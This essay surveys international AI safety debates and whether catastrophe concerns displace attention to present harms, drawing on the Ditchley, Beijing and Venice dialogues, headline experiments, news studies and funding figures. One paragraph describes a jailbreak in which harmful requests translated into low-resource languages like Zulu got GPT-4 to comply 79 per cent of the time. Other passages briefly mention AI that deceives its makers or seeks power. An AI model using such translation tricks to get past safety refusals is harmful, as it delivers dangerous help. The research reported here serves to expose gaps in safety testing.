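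The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations' telecommunications agency (ITU), lists 19 names, including Yao, Zhang, Bengio and Russell. They warned of "unacceptable risks to humanity", according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, and asked AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety.

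In Beijing in March 2024, Hinton joined them in proposing red lines that no AI system should ever be able or allowed to cross. The proposal would rule out systems that could copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their makers, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out serious cyberattacks. Silicon UK quotes their warning of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" and their comparison with the scientific cooperation that helped prevent nuclear war.

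At the third meeting, in Venice that September, the signatories called AI safety a global public good, something that benefits every country regardless of who pays for it. Futurism quotes their warning that loss of human control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all of humanity. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, they wanted developers to show their own governments that a system would not cross the Beijing red lines. They also asked states to prepare together for emergencies and to fund research on how countries could verify each other's safety claims (AGORA, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, 2024).

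According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, the July 2025 Shanghai meeting dealt with misalignment, in which AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend. The 2026 London meeting concentrated on misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports the meeting's prediction that within a year people with little technical skill would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states can manage now. The signatories mention loss of control as one of the larger challenges to come.

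These scientists describe the same danger as Bostrom and Russell, including machines that seek power and deceive their makers. The statements show that some of China's most eminent computer scientists take it seriously, but not how common that view is in China, because the organisers invite people who are willing to work on the problem.

The Chinese government has also adopted some of this language. In September 2024 a national committee on cybersecurity standards published an AI safety framework that covers bias, fraud and job losses, as well as the risk that AI will one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) quotes Zhang as saying that governments, including China's, have used the dialogues as a source for their policies. Its publisher, FAR.AI, is a Californian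 non-profit that has helped to run the dialogues, so neither it nor Zhang is a neutral judge of their influence.

Chinese officials have other reasons to talk about safety. China trails the United States in the supply of advanced chips and would gain from international rules that slowed American development. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects official statements in favour of global governance, such as Premier Li Qiang's call for a framework with broad consensus. MIRI wants an international halt to the AI race, so it has an incentive to collect encouraging statements and leave out the rest. Many of the statements it collects are also vague enough to cover rules about deepfakes. China's 2024 framework is better evidence because it specifically describes loss of control.

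### Governments and the International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, 28 countries, including China, India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England acknowledging that AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They also backed a shared review of the evidence, which became the International AI Safety Report. China Daily quotes Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the report, as saying that governments faced many questions about AI with little agreement on the technical facts.

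Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), with advice from an expert panel nominated by about 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The report covers present harms such as fraud and fake pornography as well as biological weapons and loss of control. It says that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

The nominations are weak evidence about what those governments believe. A country may nominate someone because it doesn't want others to write the rules without it, and the report's writers decide what it says, not the governments. Bengio is also among the most prominent people who fear an AI catastrophe. But the panel gives experts from Nairobi or Jakarta a chance to object to a draft, which they did not have when the Center for AI Safety wrote its one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023.

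Singapore organised a similar exercise for researchers in 2025. *Strengthening global AI Safety* describes how more than 100 experts from 11 countries agreed a list of research priorities, including ways to keep control of very capable systems. In February 2026, India became the first developing country to host a summit in the series that began at Bletchley. It named the meeting the AI Impact Summit and gave economic development a prominent place. A year earlier, France had moved the emphasis from safety to investment, so the change was not simply a preference of poorer countries.

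### The two appeals of autumn 2025

The journalist Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations in September 2025. Ressa won the Nobel Peace Prize for her reporting in the Philippines, where the government had prosecuted her. More than 200 prominent people signed, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. The dangers they listed include engineered pandemics as well as disinformation, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment and human rights violations, so people who worry mainly about present harms could sign without changing their priorities.

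The Future of Life Institute's October statement was narrower. Its signatories want to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. They include Andrew Yao; Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI; and Walter Kim, who leads the National Association of Evangelicals in the United States. Other signatories include Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the musician will.i.am and Prince Harry.

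The signatories include a friar, a populist and a pop musician, who don't share a profession or an ideology, so a background in computer science or a belief in longtermism can't easily explain why they all signed. Many signatories presumably took the scientists' word for the danger, which makes their signatures weak evidence that it exists. Nearly all are famous and few are poor, so the list can't show whether people without money or influence share the concern.

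### Africa, India and Latin America

The ILINA Program in Nairobi trains young Africans to research AI governance and safety. Its founder, the Kenyan lawyer Cecil Abungu, has also worked with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, which he wrote with several colleagues and a Canadian think tank published, argues that poorer countries have strong reasons to care about the most advanced systems, although few will build any. A country with few hospitals and weak computer security would suffer badly if somebody misused such a system, and it would have little say over the company that made it.

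Other groups are also small. AI Safety South Africa, in Cape Town, runs courses for people who want to enter the field. The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a Spanish-speaking research group, studies several kinds of catastrophe. In one project, it examined how Argentina could feed people if a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption dimmed the sun.

The computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras led the committee that drafted the Indian government's AI governance guidelines in 2025. The guidelines list loss of control as a risk, along with bias and malicious use, but one of their main principles is to prefer innovation to restraint. The committee accepted that the danger exists but gave it less priority than Western safety researchers do.

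Latin American researchers published an appeal, the Montevideo Declaration, in March 2023, less than three weeks before the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. It dealt with human rights, working conditions, misinformation and the region's dependence on foreign technology, not extinction. It is the best evidence here for the critics' charge because the signatories chose the subject themselves. They met at a machine-learning conference, so they knew the technology well, and they still put other dangers first.

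### The decolonial critique

*Decolonial AI* (2020), by Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac, is the best-known argument that AI repeats colonial patterns. Mohamed, who is South African, and Isaac both worked at DeepMind, so the argument comes from within the industry. The paper describes algorithms that discriminate, companies that use poorly paid workers to label data, and firms that test risky products in countries with weak laws. One of its examples is Cambridge Analytica, which worked on elections in Nigeria and Kenya before the scandal over its methods in Britain and the United States.

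The paper says little about superintelligence, but its question about who decides which problems count is relevant to the fear of catastrophe. Png took this further in *At the Tensions of South and North* (2022), warning that institutions can invite people from poorer countries to take part without redistributing power. A Kenyan expert may join a panel whose members have already agreed that the main subject is loss of control.

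*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), by Samuel Segun, Rachel Adams and colleagues, applies the complaint to AI safety, arguing that the global debate has largely left out African perspectives. They list election deepfakes, dependence on foreign companies for data and computing power, and job losses among the continent's own risks. They accept the idea of AI safety and call for an African safety institute and tests of AI systems in more than 25 African languages.

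There is good evidence that testing in those languages matters. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little text online, such as Zulu. GPT-4 almost always refused the requests in English, but it gave useful answers to 79 per cent of them when the researchers could choose among several of these languages. Someone who wanted help with a weapon could use the same method, so leaving Zulu out of testing endangered English speakers too. Safety researchers who care only about catastrophe therefore have a reason to accept much of Segun and Adams's agenda.

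The critique is strongest when it concerns this kind of omission. It doesn't show that Africans should worry less about catastrophe. Abungu and his colleagues also start from Africa's lack of power over the companies, but they argue that Africans should worry more. Both groups want African governments to have more influence, and they disagree mainly about which danger should come first. Growing up in Africa or California doesn't settle that question.

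### Who convenes and pays

Much of the activity outside the West depends on Western organisers or money, though not all of it.

| Activity | Participants outside the West | Who organised or paid for it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' 2023 survey | Researchers in Asia and, in small numbers, elsewhere | A Berkeley group, with money from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Yao, Zhang and other Chinese scientists | Mostly Western non-profits and Oxford University, with Chinese co-founders |
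| International AI Safety Report | Experts whom their governments nominated | The British government |
| Red lines appeal | Ressa, Santos and others | French and American non-profits and a research centre at Berkeley |
| Superintelligence statement | Yao and others | The Future of Life Institute |
| Singapore's research priorities | Experts from several Asian countries | Singapore, with help from Western researchers |
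| China's 2024 framework | Chinese officials and experts | The Chinese government |
| Montevideo Declaration | Latin American researchers | Latin American researchers |

Western organisers have the most influence over a meeting's subject and guest list. They have less influence over a survey, since AI Impacts invited people because they had published papers, not because they agreed with Tallinn or Moskovitz, who helped fund it. The funders could still affect which questions it asked, which is roughly Dietterich's complaint.

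Only the last two rows of the table provide evidence free of Western organisers, and they point in different directions. Chinese officials included the risk of a machine seizing control, but the Latin American researchers did not mention it. Neither document was isolated from Western debate, as Chinese officials, for example, read the same papers as everyone else.

### Beijing and the question of class

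Yao and Zhang are evidence against the claim that only white or Western people fear superintelligence, but they do little to rebut the claim that the fear comes from wealth or a career in technology. Yao earned doctorates from Harvard and Illinois and taught at Stanford and Princeton before he moved to Tsinghua in 2004. Zhang earned his doctorate in Washington and spent many years at Microsoft before he ran Baidu. Cave's theory about people whose status depends on their intelligence would apply to a Tsinghua dean as well as to a Stanford professor.

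The researchers in AI Impacts' surveys are less eminent, and some are students on modest stipends. But all have published at leading venues, which few people from poor families anywhere get the chance to do. The surveys include no questions about income or parents' occupations, so their results can't separate the effect of class from the effect of knowing the subject.

Even within one city, such as Nairobi, class can matter a great deal to which AI harms people raise. ILINA's fellows are graduates who study what advanced AI might do to Africa. In July 2023, a few of the city's former ChatGPT content moderators petitioned Kenya's parliament. As Crawford would have predicted, they asked it to investigate their pay, their insecure contracts and the damage to their mental health. But people petition a parliament about things it can change, and nobody seems to have asked the moderators whether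 they also fear the AI they helped to build.

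## Whether attention to catastrophe takes attention from present harms

The former moderators in Nairobi wanted some of their parliament's time. If the time a parliament gives to AI is fixed, an hour spent on extinction is an hour it can't spend on their pay. According to the priority claim, attention to catastrophe displaces attention to present harms in newsrooms and charities as well as legislatures. Crawford made this claim in 2016 when she called the fear of superintelligence a distraction. If the claim is true, even a sincere warning from a mixed group of people does some harm now, which gives the charge its practical force.

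### The argument in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*

*AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) begins with a Buddhist tale about a hare that decides the earth is ending when a fruit falls on its head. The other animals stampede after it towards the sea until a lion calms them down. Jecker and colleagues, who work mainly on medical ethics, argue that people give extinction more weight than it deserves because it makes headlines. They add that technology leaders then lead the public debate although they profit from AI, and that longtermism makes present suffering look small by comparison. In their view, this takes attention from subjects such as biased algorithms, false statements by chatbots, the replacement of creative work, misinformation and threats to privacy.

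The critics' examples show that present harms matter. In a preliminary study, the language model GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and recommended different treatments depending on a patient's race or gender. An average American household can generate a data point every six seconds, while an average household in Mozambique, where about 90 per cent of people lack internet access, generates none. Systems that learn from such data will tend to overlook Mozambicans.

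But serious harms can exist without anyone having stopped paying attention to them, and Jecker and colleagues don't measure attention. Their closest evidence is a 2023 survey in which *Nature* asked 1,600 scientists about AI in research. Sixty-nine per cent said that AI tools could lead to more reliance on pattern recognition without understanding, and 58 per cent said that results could entrench bias. The pause letter and the extinction statement came out the same year, so those warnings had not made the scientists forget such problems. The survey was about science, though, and would have prompted few people to think about extinction.

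Jecker and colleagues also complain that most discussions of AI extinction leave out other existential dangers, such as nuclear weapons and pandemics, though the extinction statement mentions both. They still recommend a "wide-angle lens" that takes catastrophe seriously alongside other concerns.

### The argument in numbered steps

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Torben Swoboda and six co-authors reconstruct the argument from press articles and interviews:

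1. Talk of existential risk from AI has these effects:
   - it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
   - technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation;
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - political leaders aim their bills at possible future AI.
2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harms that AI does today.
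3. So it distracts from the harms that AI does today.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so they dispute the premises. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the money and the fear. Executives also dominated debates about tobacco and energy, and usually played down the dangers. Companies pay attention to present harms that threaten their brands, as Google did when it withdrew an image generator that produced historically inaccurate pictures. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed bills against deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophes caused by the largest models.

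They concede that some trade-offs are real. For instance, a developer worried about bias may spend money on cleaning the training data, which might do nothing to stop an AI from escaping control. One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so he has an interest in the answer.

Their version requires critics to establish all four effects, but one would be enough if it were large. Evidence that politicians still deal with deepfakes also doesn't show how much they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Similarly, a clinic whose budget rises by 5 per cent may still have lost money to a new hospital if its budget would otherwise have risen by 15 per cent.

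### Experiments with headlines

An experiment can supply the missing comparison, at least for individual readers. Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments in 2024 for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited participants through the survey website Prolific, balanced the samples by gender and political outlook, and registered their hypotheses in advance.

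The researchers assigned some participants to read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of The New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings.

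| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.005 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.005 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
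| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The *p* value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested 69 hypotheses, and three or four of those would probably have passed the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance alone.

In experiments, reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing it. It didn't make them think AI was less capable of causing bias, misinformation or job losses, and in the first experiment it had the opposite effect. Every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

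One result supports the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. This drop didn't appear in the third experiment, which was larger. Its unadjusted *p* value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.29 points either way, so the experiment rules out a fall of more than about 0.2 points. But the two results differ by more than chance would usually produce. The third experiment had no British participants, and its participants rated every statement instead of one of each kind, so either change may have mattered.

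Häggström cites another experiment, by Friedrich in 2023, in which people who first read about AI safety concerns showed more support for tackling the problems AI ethicists study. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, takes Hoes and Gilardi's result to mean that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". Hoes is more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

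Her caution is right, because a reader can rate two worries nine out of ten, but an editor with one reporter on AI has to choose which story to assign, and a legislative committee with six days for hearings has to choose its witnesses. Editors and legislators may also respond to famous signatories and lobbyists in ways that a participant looking at five headlines does not. The experiments also can't show the effects of years of such coverage.

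Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that talk of extinction has not produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death, and that people worry more about AI when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They work for advocacy organisations and a campaign agency, so they are also recommending a strategy. If they are right, people who want rules to prevent catastrophe have a practical reason to talk about present harms too.

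### Newspapers and search engines

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, studied English-language news published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to find 16,312 articles that mentioned negative effects of AI and to sort the effects by type. An article could count under several types.

| Type of risk | Share of articles |
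|---|---|
| Societal, including job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, including privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, including over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, including abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13 per cent of the articles, nearly twice the share for existential risk. A subject in one article out of fourteen seems unlikely to have crowded out the rest. However, the figures don't measure prominence, so a front-page interview with Hinton counts the same as a paragraph on page 20. The researchers also had to leave out most of the articles they found, often because of paywalls, which probably removed some of the most influential newspapers. Because they give one figure for the whole period, we can't tell whether coverage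 of bias fell when coverage of extinction rose in the spring of 2023.

An analysis of that spring, which Häggström and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* both cite, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum later in 2023. Its author works on AI governance and is closer to the safety side than to the ethics side, but used data that anyone can check. Google searches for most of the best-known AI ethicists and their organisations held steady or rose after the pause letter, and the ethicists gained Twitter followers faster than before. The author then estimated how much interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics. Most effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The clearest exceptions were increased interest in Emily Bender and in the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, and reduced interest in copyright.

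These estimates are valid only if nothing besides general interest in AI affected interest in both subjects. That is doubtful, since a single news story could raise both. The analysis also covers only a few months after the warnings, and editors' or donors' habits could take years to change. Data on research cover a longer period. At the leading AI conferences, ethics kept its share of papers between 2020 and 2025 while safety overtook it, so safety's growth seems to have come at the expense of other subjects.

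### Money

If attention to catastrophe takes attention from present harms, this should be easiest to confirm in grants, because donors have fixed budgets. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and expects to give $1 billion in 2026. The next three funders gave about $125 million combined in 2025. These figures are often best guesses, and the same money may be counted under two funders.

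In the largest comparable effort on present harms, ten foundations planned to spend $500 million over five years on AI's effects on democracy, education, culture, work and security, including automated decisions about credit, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI* (October 2025). That comes to $100 million a year, against more than $500 million for safety from four funders in 2025. Other foundations, governments and universities also pay for work on present harms, so the real ratio is probably less lopsided.

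This gap shows which cause has richer donors, but not that one cause took money from the other. The donors are mostly different. In 2021 the Ford Foundation, one of the ten, gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after both public warnings, it gave $1.33 million over three years, almost quadrupling its yearly support.

If Dustin Moskovitz lost interest in AI safety, his foundation would be more likely to spend the money on its other causes, such as global health, than on audits of police software. AI safety therefore competes most directly with other causes inside effective altruism. Jecker and colleagues quote the philosopher Amia Srinivasan's question, "why invest in anti-malarial nets when there's a robot apocalypse to halt?" They also report that William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, concedes that longtermism favours moving resources from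 present concerns such as global poverty to preventing extinction. AI safety took around 40 per cent of Coefficient Giving's grants in 2025, if the reported total of about $1 billion is right. Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund directed 86 per cent of its grants that year to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

The charge that the warnings take money from the world's poorest people is therefore stronger than the charge that they take money from victims of biased software. Malaria still kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. Whether the donors are wrong depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is and how much their grants reduce the danger, not on how wealthy they are.

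### Laws and public bodies

In Britain, the two kinds of harm did compete for attention. At the government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, three of the four discussions of risk dealt mainly with catastrophic dangers, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness. The government argued that international and national bodies already dealt with present harms, which is a reasonable way to divide the work if those bodies do their part. It also set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. In February 2025 it renamed this the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would focus on the most serious risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

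As the critics had predicted, a public body with limited staff dropped its work on bias in favour of bigger dangers. But the institute kept some present harms, including fraud and images of child sexual abuse. Politics may explain the choice better than fear of superintelligence does. The new American government, which Britain wanted as a partner, was hostile to work on bias and unenthusiastic about AI safety.

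According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation, though it did not rule out catastrophe. The article argues that a list of immediate harms drawn up in rich countries can also leave out people in poorer ones, and cites the misinformation campaigns that Kenya suffered before chatbots existed.

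California legislated on AI catastrophe in 2025 without dropping present harms from its agenda. On 29 September Governor Newsom signed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious safety incidents. Two weeks later he signed another requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. He also vetoed a bill to limit employers' use of software to discipline and dismiss workers, but he objected to the burden on businesses, not to the subject.

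A single measure can also address both present harms and catastrophic risks. In an executive order of October 2023, President Biden directed government agencies to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. The order's definition covered discriminatory outputs as well as unforeseen behaviour and the risk of misuse, so one team could look for all three. The order also dealt with fraud, privacy and job losses, and it required companies to report the results of safety tests on their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order, including its provisions on both kinds of harm, on 20 January 2025.
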